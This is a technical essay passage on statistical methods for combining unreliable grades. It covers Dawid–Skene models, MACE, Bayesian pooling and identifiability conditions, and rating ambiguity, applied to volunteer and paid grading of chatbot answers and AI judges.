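Zhao and colleagues go further and call the original results incorrect because the prevalences are redundant. That seems too strong. When EM has converged, each prevalence equals the average of the corresponding class probabilities, but this is a normal property of the maximum, not a sign of error. Scarce data alone could explain the odd certainties. The alternatives don't establish the truth about patient 36 either, because the estimate for category 3 fell from 96% to 60% when Swartz and colleagues changed the prior.

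According to Swartz and colleagues, Dawid and Skene warned that EM is certain to reach only a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall. They also thought it naive to expect the theoretical guarantees for large samples to hold in a model with so many unknowns. They treated the first anaesthetist's three readings as independent opinions, but a doctor who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same way again. That anaesthetist chose the same category all three times for 32 of the 45 patients.

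A simulation by Zhao and colleagues suggests how much data is needed to estimate error rates. In each of 1,000 runs, six simulated reviewers with known accuracies and independent errors graded the same 100 cases on a four-point scale. The typical error in an estimated accuracy was between 7 and 11 percentage points when reviewers were right 70% or 80% of the time, and about 15 points when they were right half the time. These figures are for the team's own version of EM and for reviewers who each graded all 100 cases, but few volunteers grade that many responses.

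### Fewer numbers per grader

Most variants of the model have fewer parameters to estimate. The simplest gives each grader one accuracy for all classes, so a grader's pass counts as strongly for a response as their fail would count against it. This works well when graders differ mainly in how careful they are, but it can't represent leniency. If 90% of responses are good, a volunteer who passes everything looks 90% accurate, and this variant gives their passes as much weight as those of a grader who reads each answer.

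Hovy and colleagues (2013) proposed a compromise called MACE, for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. It assumes that a grader sometimes knows the true class and reports it, and at other times "spams", which means picking a grade out of habit without regard to the response. If t is the share of responses on which the grader reports the true class, and b_k is how often the grader picks grade k when spamming, the probability of giving grade k to a response of class j is

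t + (1 − t) × b_k if k = j, and (1 − t) × b_k otherwise.

For pass/fail grades, this is another way of writing the confusion matrix. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 + t, so any grader who does better than chance fits the formula. If Chloe is right about the tax answers, Ana's 100% and 25% add up to 1.25, so t is 0.25. Under MACE's model, Ana judges a quarter of the answers and passes the rest unread, but she could equally have read them all and been too lenient.

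On longer scales, MACE needs far fewer parameters. A five-point scale takes five per grader instead of 20, and *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018) describes this reduction as MACE's purpose. But MACE assumes that a grader's mistakes don't depend on the correct grade, so it can't represent a volunteer who grades poor responses reliably but gives a 4 to everything that deserves a 5. It also assumes that a worker's personal bias completely determines some labels and has no effect on the rest. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) instead uses a model in which bias influences every label to some degree.

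The value of t also serves as a trust score for each grader, even when the graders aren't people. *Unsupervised Ranking and Aggregation of Label Descriptions for Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2022) treats copies of an automatic text classifier as the graders, gives each copy a different description of the categories, and uses the trust scores to rank the descriptions.

In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) instead extend the Dawid–Skene model. They call it "justifiably popular" but add a difficulty parameter for each item, because the original does not reproduce the distribution of real ratings.

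### Priors and pooling

A Bayesian version keeps the confusion matrices but starts with a prior, an assumption about which error rates are plausible before any grades come in. The prior acts like a set of imagined earlier grades. If a volunteer grades two bad responses and correctly gives both a failing grade, the maximum likelihood estimate of their specificity is 100%. With a prior equivalent to ten imagined grades of bad responses, eight of them correct, the estimate is (2 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 83%. With the same prior and 200 correct grades out of 200, it would be 99%, because the imagined grades matter less as real ones accumulate.

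Priors also prevent the false certainties that come from estimated rates of exactly zero. If we add one right grade and one wrong grade to each tax grader's record for each class, the first round of EM gives answer 1 a 95% chance of being good instead of 100%, and answer 5 a 16% chance instead of 0%. Answer 3 comes out at almost exactly 50%.

In a model with partial pooling, the imagined grades are based on the other graders' data instead of guesswork. The model estimates both the crowd's typical error rates and each grader's own, and pulls each grader's estimates towards the typical values, most strongly for those who have graded least. Complete pooling gives every grader the same confusion matrix. Unpooled models, such as the original Dawid–Skene model and MACE, estimate each grader separately.

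Pooling suits volunteer projects, where a few people do most of the grading. A full five-point matrix has 20 error rates, so fitting one for each of OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers would mean estimating 270,000 error rates, more than half the number of ratings the project collected. Three ratings are too few to estimate a volunteer's 20 error rates, but pooling provides a reasonable default. That default is less reasonable if occasional volunteers differ from regular ones, because the regulars supply most of the evidence about what is typical.

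### When the model beats a majority vote

If the error rates are known, the model is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote of A, B and C. The model's answer always matches A's grade, because that grade outweighs the other two combined. If all three graders were instead right 80% of the time, their grades would have equal weight, and the model and the majority would agree on every response, provided half the responses were good.

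Adding graders narrows the gap between the majority vote and the correctly weighted vote. With three graders as good as A and six as weak as B, the majority is right 91% of the time and the weighted vote 97%. The model helps most when graders are few and very unequal, but it is also hard to tell who the good graders are from few grades.

Researchers have tested aggregation on tasks with known answers since paid online labour became cheap. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared labels from paid Mechanical Turk workers with existing expert labels on five text tasks: identifying emotions, rating the similarity of words, judging whether one statement follows from another, putting events in order and choosing the meanings of words. The workers' labels agreed closely with the experts' on all five. When ordinary labels are already that good, a more sophisticated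 way of combining them can correct few errors.

In the broadest of these comparisons, *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), Zheng, Li and colleagues ran 17 methods on five real datasets from crowdsourcing platforms. Six of the methods, including Dawid–Skene, used confusion matrices, and five used a single accuracy or weight per worker. Majority vote, the mean and the median were simple baselines. No method was consistently the best, and a method that did well on one dataset could do worse on another.

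A small example in the same study shows how weighting workers can help and how fragile the benefit can be. Three workers say whether pairs of product names refer to the same product. There are six pairs, two of which really match. The majority vote gets one matching pair wrong and ties on the other, which one worker skipped. Zheng and colleagues then apply a method that gives each worker one weight. It breaks the tie at random, in this case in favour of a match. It then counts three apparent mistakes for one worker, two for another and one for the third, who gets the most weight. After further rounds, all six answers are correct. But if the tie had gone the other way, each worker would have had two apparent mistakes and all three weights would have been equal, so the best worker's answers would have counted no more than the others'.

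An earlier benchmark by Sheshadri and Lease (2013) was more favorable to the Dawid–Skene approach. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* reports that the most consistent performer among the several methods compared was one built on confusion matrices.

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) compared six models that differed in how they treated ability, difficulty and pooling. Using four datasets with different amounts of random, spam-like labelling, they examined how well each model matched expert labels, predicted new labels, described individual annotators and identified difficult items. A model can tie with majority vote on the labels and still be worth fitting, because majority vote doesn't estimate who is spamming or how likely a label is to be wrong.

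Gandhi and colleagues' results on wetland photographs are consistent with the same arithmetic. The Dawid–Skene model helped with the paid workers' votes, where identifying the careful workers could improve the results a lot. The volunteers' majority vote was already mostly right, which left little room for improvement, and the model made the results worse.

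## What grades alone can determine

With eighteen tax grades, Ana's solution and Chloe's both remain possible. More grades would distinguish them only if the two solutions predict different patterns of grades in the long run. If grades are pass/fail and errors are independent, fairly simple algebra shows when they do.

### Counting patterns and unknowns

When two people grade the same responses, there are four possible patterns for each response: both pass it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of the four patterns add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary. The Dawid–Skene model has five unknowns for two graders, which is too many for three free shares to determine: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence of good responses. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the number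 of free shares and unknowns for up to five graders.

| Graders | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, construct an example with two graders in which half the responses are good. Both graders pass 31% of responses, both fail 31%, and each is alone in passing 19%. These shares would result if the first grader were right 80% of the time and the second 70%. They would also result if the graders were right 90% and 65% of the time, or 65% and 90%. Grading a million more responses wouldn't show which grader is better, because the four shares would stay the same.

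Three graders give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, so none are left to test the model's assumptions. Four graders give six more frequencies than unknowns, and researchers can use the extra six to check the model's fit.

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, point out that if only two graders are informative and the rest grade at random, the random grades add no information and the problem is the same as with only two graders.

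### A second group of responses

Two graders can be enough if they grade two groups of responses. Hui and Walter showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). The groups must have different prevalences, and each test must have the same error rates in both. The two groups then supply six frequencies, three each, for estimating six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences.

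The reason this works is that a better grader's pass rate responds more strongly to a change in prevalence. The strength of the response is

d = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 0 for someone who grades at random and 1 for someone who is always right. Suppose the two graders above are really right 80% and 70% of the time, so that d is 0.6 and 0.4. In a second group, where 80% of responses are good, their pass rates rise from 50% to 68% and 62%. The increases of 18 and 12 points are in the ratio 3 to 2, like the values of d. Graders who are right 90% and 65% of the time would have increases in the ratio 8 to 3, so the second group rules them out. The shares of responses that both graders pass then fix the remaining unknowns.

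Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3%. These patients came from the same sanatorium study, however, so the check was not fully independent.

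A team grading chatbot responses could use easy and hard prompts as the two groups. But graders probably err more often on hard prompts, which breaks the requirement of equal error rates. With six frequencies and six unknowns, the team has no way to detect the problem. Using two chatbots as the groups requires assuming that graders err at the same rates on both. The method becomes unstable when the prevalences are close, because it then relies on the ratio of two tiny differences in pass rates.

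### Solving for three graders

With three graders, one group is enough. The solution starts from the covariance of two graders, which for pass/fail grades is the share of responses that both pass minus the product of their pass rates. If their errors are independent given the class, their grades can be related only because both respond to the class. The covariance of graders 1 and 2 is then

C₁₂ = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

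where p is the prevalence of good responses. Combining the three covariances cancels the other graders' values of d:

C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃ = p(1 − p) × d₁²

Suppose half the responses are good, and three graders each grade 80% of good responses and 80% of bad responses correctly, with independent errors. Each grader passes half the responses, and any two both pass 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34% of them. The covariance between any two graders' grades is therefore 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, and p(1 − p)d² is also 0.09 for each grader. Here p is the share of responses that are good, and d is the difference between a grader's pass rates on good and bad responses. We still need to know p to get d.

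The prevalence comes from how the three grades vary together. For each response, take each grader's grade (1 or 0) minus that grader's pass rate, and multiply the three differences. The average of this product is the third moment:

T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × d₁ × d₂ × d₃

If the graders beat chance, T is positive when fewer than half of the responses are good, negative when more than half are, and zero when exactly half are. Dividing T by the square root of C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃ cancels the d values and leaves (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which depends only on the prevalence p.

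In the example, all three graders pass 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26% of responses. Multiplying out the definition of T gives

T = 0.26 − 3 × 0.34 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5³ = 0

so the prevalence is 50%. Then d² = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 and d = 0.6. A grader's sensitivity is the pass rate plus (1 − p)d, or 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%. The share of bad responses that the grader passes is the pass rate minus p × d, or 0.5 − 0.3 = 20%, so the specificity is also 80%. The grades alone have recovered the error rates.

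Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas of this kind to show how the model uses raw data. The formulas count agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy, so shared mistakes make graders look more accurate than they are. Pepe and Janes were also intrigued that the pass rates don't directly affect the estimated prevalence. If lenient graders passed 80% of responses, the model could still estimate that only half are good.

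Three graders can also be enough when there are more than two classes. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) gives two conditions: the three must grade enough of the same responses, and their confusion matrices must be non-singular. A matrix is singular if, for instance, the grader gives the same mix of 4s and 5s to good and excellent responses, so their grades can't help to separate those two classes.

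### Which class is the good one

However many people grade, their grades alone cannot show which class of responses is good and which is bad. Suppose 70% of responses are good and every grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Swapping the names of the classes gives a second account, in which 30% of responses are good and every grader has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 10%. Every pattern of grades has the same probability under both accounts.

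The covariances show which graders tend to agree with one another, but not which side is right. Determining that requires an assumption from outside the data. Hui and Walter suggest assuming that the established test beats chance. Bonald and Combes assume that the graders beat chance on average, which allows some to be worse than chance. Anyone who starts EM from the majority vote implicitly makes a similar assumption, because EM usually converges to the solution in which the majority is mostly right.

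If the model wrongly assumes that volunteers do better than chance, its results will be backwards. For example, if 30% of the responses are good, but the responses are so misleading that volunteers are right only 40% of the time, the model will estimate that volunteers are right 60% of the time and that 70% of the responses are good. With five classes, there are 120 ways to assign the class names. When graders are only slightly better than chance on average, even choosing between two assignments takes a lot of data.

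### How many responses it takes

An identifiable quantity can still be very hard to estimate. The three graders who are right 80% of the time produce nearly the same distribution of grades as three others who have a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 86.7% and grade a set in which 60% of responses are good. Both trios have pass rates of 50% and covariances of 0.09, so they differ only in how often each combination of three grades occurs. All three graders pass 26.0% of responses in the first trio and 24.9% in the second, and the other seven combinations differ by just as little. In a set of 100 responses, that is a difference of about one response per combination.

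With 100 responses and the graders who are right 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points if there were an answer key. Reaching 5 points without a key takes about 480 responses, or about 390,000 if the graders are right only 60% of the time.

The eighteen tax grades are too few for the formulas to work. Ben and Chloe agree exactly as often as they would by chance, so their covariance is zero, and solving for Ana's d means dividing by zero.

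Even in a large dataset, graders' error rates on a rare class can be hard to estimate. Walter and Irwig describe three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men, or about 91, had pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. It estimated the readers' false-positive rates to within about half a percentage point, but its estimate of the second reader's miss rate, 36%, had a standard error of 17 points. The same problem arises when 95% of a chatbot's responses are good, because there are few bad responses from which to estimate how often graders catch them.

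Most volunteers also grade only a small part of a dataset. Bonald and Combes studied this case for graders with one accuracy each, assuming that half the items belong to each class. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number of responses needed to estimate every grader's d to within ε is proportional to

1 / (α² × a⁴ × ε²)

Here α is the chance that a grader grades any given response, and a is roughly the d of the most informative graders. Bonald and Combes proved that no method can succeed with substantially fewer in the hardest cases, and gave an algorithm that achieves this rate.

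Halving the error takes four times as many responses. Graders who are right 60% of the time need 81 times as many responses as graders who are right 80% of the time to reach the same error, even though the prevalence is known here. α is squared because the method learns from responses that two graders have both graded. If each volunteer grades a random 1% of 10,000 responses, each grades 100, but two volunteers have only one response in common on average.

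Longer scales spread the same number of grades over more cells of a volunteer's confusion matrix. If a volunteer grades 50 responses on a five-point scale and two belong to the lowest class, four of the matrix's 20 free numbers must be estimated from those two grades. Models that treat the grades as ordered have fewer numbers to estimate.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) estimates the confusion matrices from pairs of graders only, because pairs require less data than triples. On a five-point scale, two graders can produce 25 combinations of grades, while three can produce 125. With K classes, estimating the frequencies for triples equally well would take at least about K times as many shared responses. But the pairwise method requires that for each class, some grader almost never gives the grade for that class to responses of another class.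 Volunteers who give a 5 only to excellent responses would meet this requirement for the top class, but it is likely to be harder to meet for middling grades such as 3.

### Graders with no responses in common

The pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount. Suppose Ana shares responses with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe share none. If the prevalence is known, the grades determine the product of Ana's and Ben's d and the product of Ben's and Chloe's. If both products are 0.36, all three graders could have a d of 0.6 (right 80% of the time), or Ben could have a d of 0.9 (right 95% of the time) and the other two 0.4 (right 70% of the time). Responses graded by both Ana and Chloe would distinguish these cases, because the product of their d values would be 0.36 in the first and 0.16 in the second.

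*Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general condition for pass/fail grades and one accuracy per grader. If we draw a line between any two graders who graded many of the same responses, the accuracies are identifiable only if each connected group of graders contains a loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. The graders must also beat chance on average. A loop of four doesn't help, because raising the accuracy of alternate graders around the loop and lowering the rest can leave every product unchanged.

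A sensible-looking design can fail this test. If one regular and one newcomer grade each response, every line joins a regular to a newcomer, so there are no odd loops. Having a third person grade enough of the responses would fix this.

If two groups of graders have graded no responses in common, the model has to estimate each group separately. The assumption that graders beat chance on average must then hold within each group, because otherwise the model could swap "good" and "bad" in one group but not the other.

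Designated graders can connect people who never grade the same response. If grader 1 shares responses with grader 2, grader 2 with grader 3, and grader 3 with grader 4, then for pass/fail grades from the same mix of responses

C₁₄ = C₁₂ × C₃₄ / C₂₃

*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) extends this idea to full confusion matrices. The error in the filled-in values shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of shared responses. It grows quickly when the linking graders are weak, which would mean dividing by a small C₂₃ in the pass/fail formula. A project that can assign work should therefore give the linking role to graders who seem careful and expect to stay.

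### Checking probabilities against unreliable grades

Estimated error rates can be useful even when nobody needs a verdict on each response. Suppose an AI judge gives each response a probability of being good. The judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the responses given a probability of 80% are good. Checking this against raw volunteer grades gives a biased answer, because lenient volunteers make a calibrated judge look too pessimistic. Collecting more responses does not remove the bias.

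Hanada and Futami correct the grades instead. They estimate each grader's error rates, subtract the grader's rate of passing bad responses from each grade (1 or 0), and divide by d, the grader's rate of passing good responses minus the rate of passing bad ones. For a grader who is right 80% of the time on both good and bad responses, a pass becomes 1.33 and a fail becomes −0.33. No single response can have these values, but their average over many responses approaches the true share of good ones. For a grader who is right 60% of the time, the corrected values are 3 and −2, so the average is much noisier. If the model is correct and the grades are informative enough, the error in the estimated rates shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

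In one experiment, simulated graders with independent errors labelled data about people's incomes. Measured against the original labels, the predictions' average calibration error was 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting the predictions to fit the graders' raw labels raised it to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to fit the corrected labels reduced it to 0.8. The correction did not always help, and on another dataset one of the three adjustment methods made calibration worse.

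Hanada and Futami also used real human labels, three per image, for a task of telling animals from vehicles. Fitting an image classifier's probabilities to the average human label cut the apparent calibration error from 2.8 points to 0.5 when measured against the same kind of label, but calibration got worse when measured against the dataset's original labels. Fitting to the corrected labels improved calibration against the original labels, even though people's errors weren't guaranteed to be independent. This is only modest evidence that the correction would work on open-ended responses, because whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle is a much clearer question than whether a chatbot's advice is good.

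## Whether an open-ended response has one true grade

A grader can be wrong only if the response has a correct grade, and the Dawid–Skene model assumes that every response has one. Transcription tasks nearly always have one correct answer, so agreement between people is much stronger evidence of correctness there than in pass/fail grading.

### When two transcriptions match

Suppose two volunteers each independently get 10% of words wrong, and a wrong word is equally likely to be any of 20 alternatives. Both get a given word right 0.9² = 81% of the time, and both make the same mistake 0.1² × 1/20 = 0.05% of the time. When their words match, they are therefore right about 1,620 times as often as they are wrong.

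With pass/fail grades, two graders who are both wrong always give the same grade. If each grader independently errs on 10% of responses, matching grades are right 0.81/0.01 = 81 times as often as they are wrong. If each errs on 30%, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

Real transcription errors are less evenly spread. If half of all mistakes take the same form, such as reading an 8 as a 3, the ratio for transcription is about 310 to 1, still well above 81.

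Pavlichenko, Stelmakh and Ustalov (2021), in *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY*, measured how much combining transcripts reduces errors. For each of several thousand short audiobook recordings whose text was already known, seven paid workers on the platform Toloka typed out what they heard. A method called ROVER lined up the seven transcripts and took a majority vote on each word. On the clearer test recordings, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the true text) was 18.9% for one randomly chosen transcript and 7.3% after voting. On the harder recordings, it fell from 27.3% to 13.4%.

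These workers had passed an entrance test, and the researchers removed those who later made too many mistakes, which they could do only because they had the answers. Voting also helped less than it would have if the workers' errors were independent. If seven workers each had an independent 18.9% chance of getting each word wrong, a majority would be wrong on less than 3% of words. Many of the mistakes must have been in the same difficult passages.

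Volunteer projects follow a similar procedure. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, describe AnnoTate, a Zooniverse project on artists' letters and diaries. At least three volunteers transcribed each line without seeing one another's work, and the line stayed open until their versions agreed closely enough. But Blickhan and colleagues call transcription "often-subjective" and note that even experienced readers of old handwriting can disagree about the correct transcription.

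Volunteers on another project, Notes from Nature, annotated images of pressed plants rather than transcribing. *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images* reports that they were 93.5% accurate individually and 96.5% accurate by a majority of three. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every image, the majority would have been 98.8% accurate.

Workers can disagree because a task has many right answers, as translation does. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared their transcripts with an existing set of crowdsourced translations. Agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha, based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into another) was 0.77 to 0.86 for the English transcripts and 0.37 to 0.42 for the translations. Even when the researchers used the answer key to pick the best of ten translations of each sentence, the chosen translations had a word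 error rate of 28% to 37%. Much of that error may come from good translations that are worded differently from the answer key.

### Comparing written answers

A chatbot's answer is more like a translation than a transcript, but researchers can still make use of the fact that independent mistakes tend to differ. They can ask people to answer the chatbot's questions themselves, and then measure how close the chatbot comes to what those people wrote. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a method of this kind, called AQER:

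1. A language model converts each worker's answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The average of the vectors for a question serves as a stand-in for the correct answer.
3. Each worker's score is the average similarity between their answers and the stand-ins.
4. The method recalculates the stand-ins, giving more weight to workers with higher scores, and repeats until the weights settle.

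The chatbot's score on a question is the similarity between its answer and the final stand-in. The procedure alternates between answers and graders much as the EM algorithm does. Its measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If each of M answers has a similarity of s to the truth, and the rest of each vector is unrelated noise, the average has a similarity of about

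s / √(s² + (1 − s²)/M)

With s = 0.6, this is 0.86 for five workers and 0.98 for forty.

In two tests, forty paid workers from the platform Prolific read short Wikipedia passages and answered 15 questions from memory. AQER's scores for the workers correlated at 0.950 and 0.915 with grades from two of the researchers. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, reached 0.888 and 0.793 as a judge.

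AQER is designed for factual questions with one correct answer, and it can fail when too many workers give the same wrong answer or when all of them write "I don't know". It would also work poorly on questions that have several good answers. If half the workers recommend one sensible course of action and half recommend another, and the vectors for the two answers are unrelated, their average has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A vague answer that mentions both could score higher than either.

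Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, extend aggregation to translations, rankings and other complex answers by modelling the distances between them. They advise against aggregating when annotators share a bias or the instructions are ambiguous, and say that having many equally valid answers can also be a reason not to aggregate. Grades are simpler data than written answers, but the same problems can arise.

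### Four reasons to disagree about a short answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the deadline for filing a UK tax return online, and it correctly replies "31 January". Half the volunteers pass the answer, and the other half fail it because they wanted something longer, perhaps with a warning about penalties. The split has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

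Volunteers may disagree because some were careless and misread the question or clicked the wrong button. Many of them would change their grade if they graded the answer again a week later. Latent-class models handle this kind of disagreement well.

Volunteers may split because the rubric is ambiguous. "Is this a good answer?", for example, leaves open whether completeness counts. The team can add a sentence, such as "Pass any correct answer, however short", and have the volunteers grade again. If the split disappears, the ambiguity caused it. A model fitted to the original grades could not have identified which reading the team intended.

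A volunteer may think that a pass and a fail are both reasonable, and pick one only because the form requires it. If asked to grade the same response a week later, they may well pick the other and look careless. Letting volunteers tick every grade they consider reasonable distinguishes those who accept more than one grade from those who are careless.

Graders may disagree because they want different things from a response. People filing their first tax return may want an explanation, while accountants may just want the date. People in each group would repeat their own grade if asked again, and would tick only one grade even if allowed to tick several. A clearer rubric can make the two groups' grades match, but only by choosing one group's idea of a good answer over the other's.

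### How a point of view becomes an error rate

A latent-class model has no category for legitimate disagreement. Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answers, and two groups of volunteers each apply their own standards perfectly.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Volunteers who accept short answers | Volunteers who want an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and explained | 40% | pass | pass |
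| Correct but terse | 40% | pass | fail |
| Wrong | 20% | fail | fail |

Seven of ten volunteers accept terse answers, the other three want explanations, and all ten grade every answer. A Dawid–Skene model with two classes fits these grades best when it puts the terse answers in the good class. It then estimates that 80% of the answers are good and that the three stricter volunteers have a sensitivity of 50%. These volunteers therefore appear to fail half of the good answers by mistake, although they applied their own standard without error.

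If the volunteers are split five to five, the best fit puts the terse answers in the bad class. The chatbot's score drops to 40%, and the volunteers who accept short answers now have a specificity of only 33%. But if 20% of answers were explained and 40% were wrong, the same ten volunteers' grades would put the terse answers in the good class. The model picks whichever grouping leaves less variation within the classes, which depends on how common the other two kinds of answers are, not on whether "31 January" is a good answer.

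A model with three classes would fit perfectly and identify the terse answers as a separate group, but someone would still have to decide whether that group counts as good.

The model can also turn a difference of opinion into near certainty. Suppose it estimates that every volunteer is right 80% of the time on both good and bad answers, and that half of all answers are good. If seven of ten volunteers pass an answer, the odds that it is good are 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. That is reasonable if the three fails were slips. But if 30% of people think the answer is too short, collecting more grades will keep the split near 70 to 30 and push the model's probability even closer to 100%.

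### Grades that cannot reveal their own ambiguity

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where a grader could reasonably give a response more than one grade. Most grading forms hide this ambiguity because they allow only one choice.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), includes a model of how grades come about. Each grader has a stable set of grades that they would endorse if they read carefully. Inattention may change this set, and the form then makes the grader choose one grade from it. For a single response, the shares of the grades are

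O = F × E × θ

where θ gives the share of graders with each stable set, E the probabilities that inattention changes one set into another, and F the probabilities of choosing each grade from a set. Guerdan and colleagues proved that even if nobody is ever inattentive, O determines θ only when the form has an option for every possible set.

The even split on the tax answer could mean that half the volunteers would accept only a pass and half only a fail, or that all of them consider both grades reasonable and choose at random. Both cases produce the same grades for this answer, however many people grade it. Adding a third option, "either grade would be reasonable", would distinguish them.

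The problem is worse when researchers use such grades to test an AI judge. Suppose a pass and a fail are both reasonable for 40% of responses, and the volunteers and the judge agree exactly on how good every response is. If the volunteers always pass the borderline cases and the judge always fails them, their grades will match on only 60% of responses. A judge that is worse at assessing quality but tends to pass borderline cases could easily score higher.

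Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial AI models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. They found that the usual method, which compares the judge with single forced choices, could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using sets of reasonable grades. This is good evidence that the format of the grading form matters, but the verdicts still aren't purely factual. To decide which responses to block as toxic, for example, someone must choose how many people have to consider "toxic" a reasonable label, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision.

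### Five graders and one reply

Data on open-ended conversation show how often graders disagree, but not why. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had professional writers create dialogues on everyday tasks such as planning a trip or fixing a printer. AI models then wrote alternative replies. Five paid graders scored how similar each AI reply was to the writer's own in content and style, and judged whether the AI reply was reasonable.

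All five graders agreed in about 25% of cases, and the mean Cohen's kappa was 0.33. Agreement this low could occur even if every reply had a true grade. If each grader independently found that grade 76% of the time, all five would find it in about 25% of cases (0.76⁵).

Graders agreed most about two kinds of replies that the researchers had added as a check, random replies and paraphrases of the writer's own. They disagreed more about replies that were neither clearly unrelated nor nearly identical to the writer's. Real ambiguity could explain this, but so could careful people finding some judgments harder than others. Subasic and colleagues interpret disagreement as a sign of difficulty, which assumes that a right answer exists.

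They also tested whether their dialogues allow many different replies. GPT-4o wrote two continuations for each of 100 dialogue turns and judged them to have similar content 93% of the time, compared with 74% for general open-ended questions. But two answers from one model mostly show how consistent that model is, and people might give good replies that it seldom produces.

The instructions in this study settle some questions of taste with fixed rules. If the AI's reply contained everything in the writer's reply but was wordier, graders could give it at most 3 out of 5 for content. The grade therefore depends partly on how much the writer happened to say. If the writer had answered the tax question with "31 January", an AI reply that added the penalties would lose points, but if the writer had mentioned the penalties, an AI reply of "31 January" would lose points for leaving them out.

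This may have affected which AI model scored higher. The graders scored GPT-3.5 above its successor GPT-4o, which surprised the researchers. They examined 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed and found that GPT-4o tended to be wordier and less engaging. With a rubric that rewarded thoroughness, GPT-4o might have scored higher for the same replies.

### Keeping the disagreement in the results

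The simplest alternative to a single verdict is to report the distribution of grades. "31 January" would then be recorded as an answer that half of volunteers pass, without treating either half as wrong. However, the distribution mixes slips with differences of opinion, and it is imprecise for individual responses. With five volunteers and an even split in the population, the standard error of the pass rate is 22 percentage points. Averages over hundreds of responses are much more precise, so this approach works better for comparing chatbots than for judging one answer.

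A team can also analyse groups of graders separately. In the example with three kinds of answers, the chatbot scores 80% with volunteers who accept short answers and 40% with those who want explanations. A panel with seven volunteers from the first group and three from the second gives an average pass rate of 68%, which matches neither group's score. Separate scores are more useful to somebody who knows which group they are serving.

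The groups are hard to find. A team can ask volunteers about their background, but it may not think to ask about the difference that matters. It can also infer the groups from the grades if the volunteers have graded enough of the same responses. But a cluster of volunteers who pass almost everything might share a lenient standard, or they might not be reading the responses.

Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to posts, takes another approach. Volunteers write notes and rate whether other people's notes are helpful. The system does not simply publish the notes with the highest average ratings, because a large group could then push through notes that only its own members like. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

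r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, and i_u is how generous the user is. f_u and f_n are the user's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoint that the system infers from the ratings. Their product is large when the user and the note are on the same side. i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint, and the system normally shows a note as helpful only if its i_n is at least 0.40.

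The same equation could apply to grades of chatbot answers. Suppose 80% of volunteers accept short answers and 20% want explanations, and the two groups are equally generous. A short answer gets a pass from 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one, while a fuller answer gets a pass from 75% of each.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall pass rate | Midpoint between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
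| Terse answer | 95% | 20% | 80% | 57.5% |
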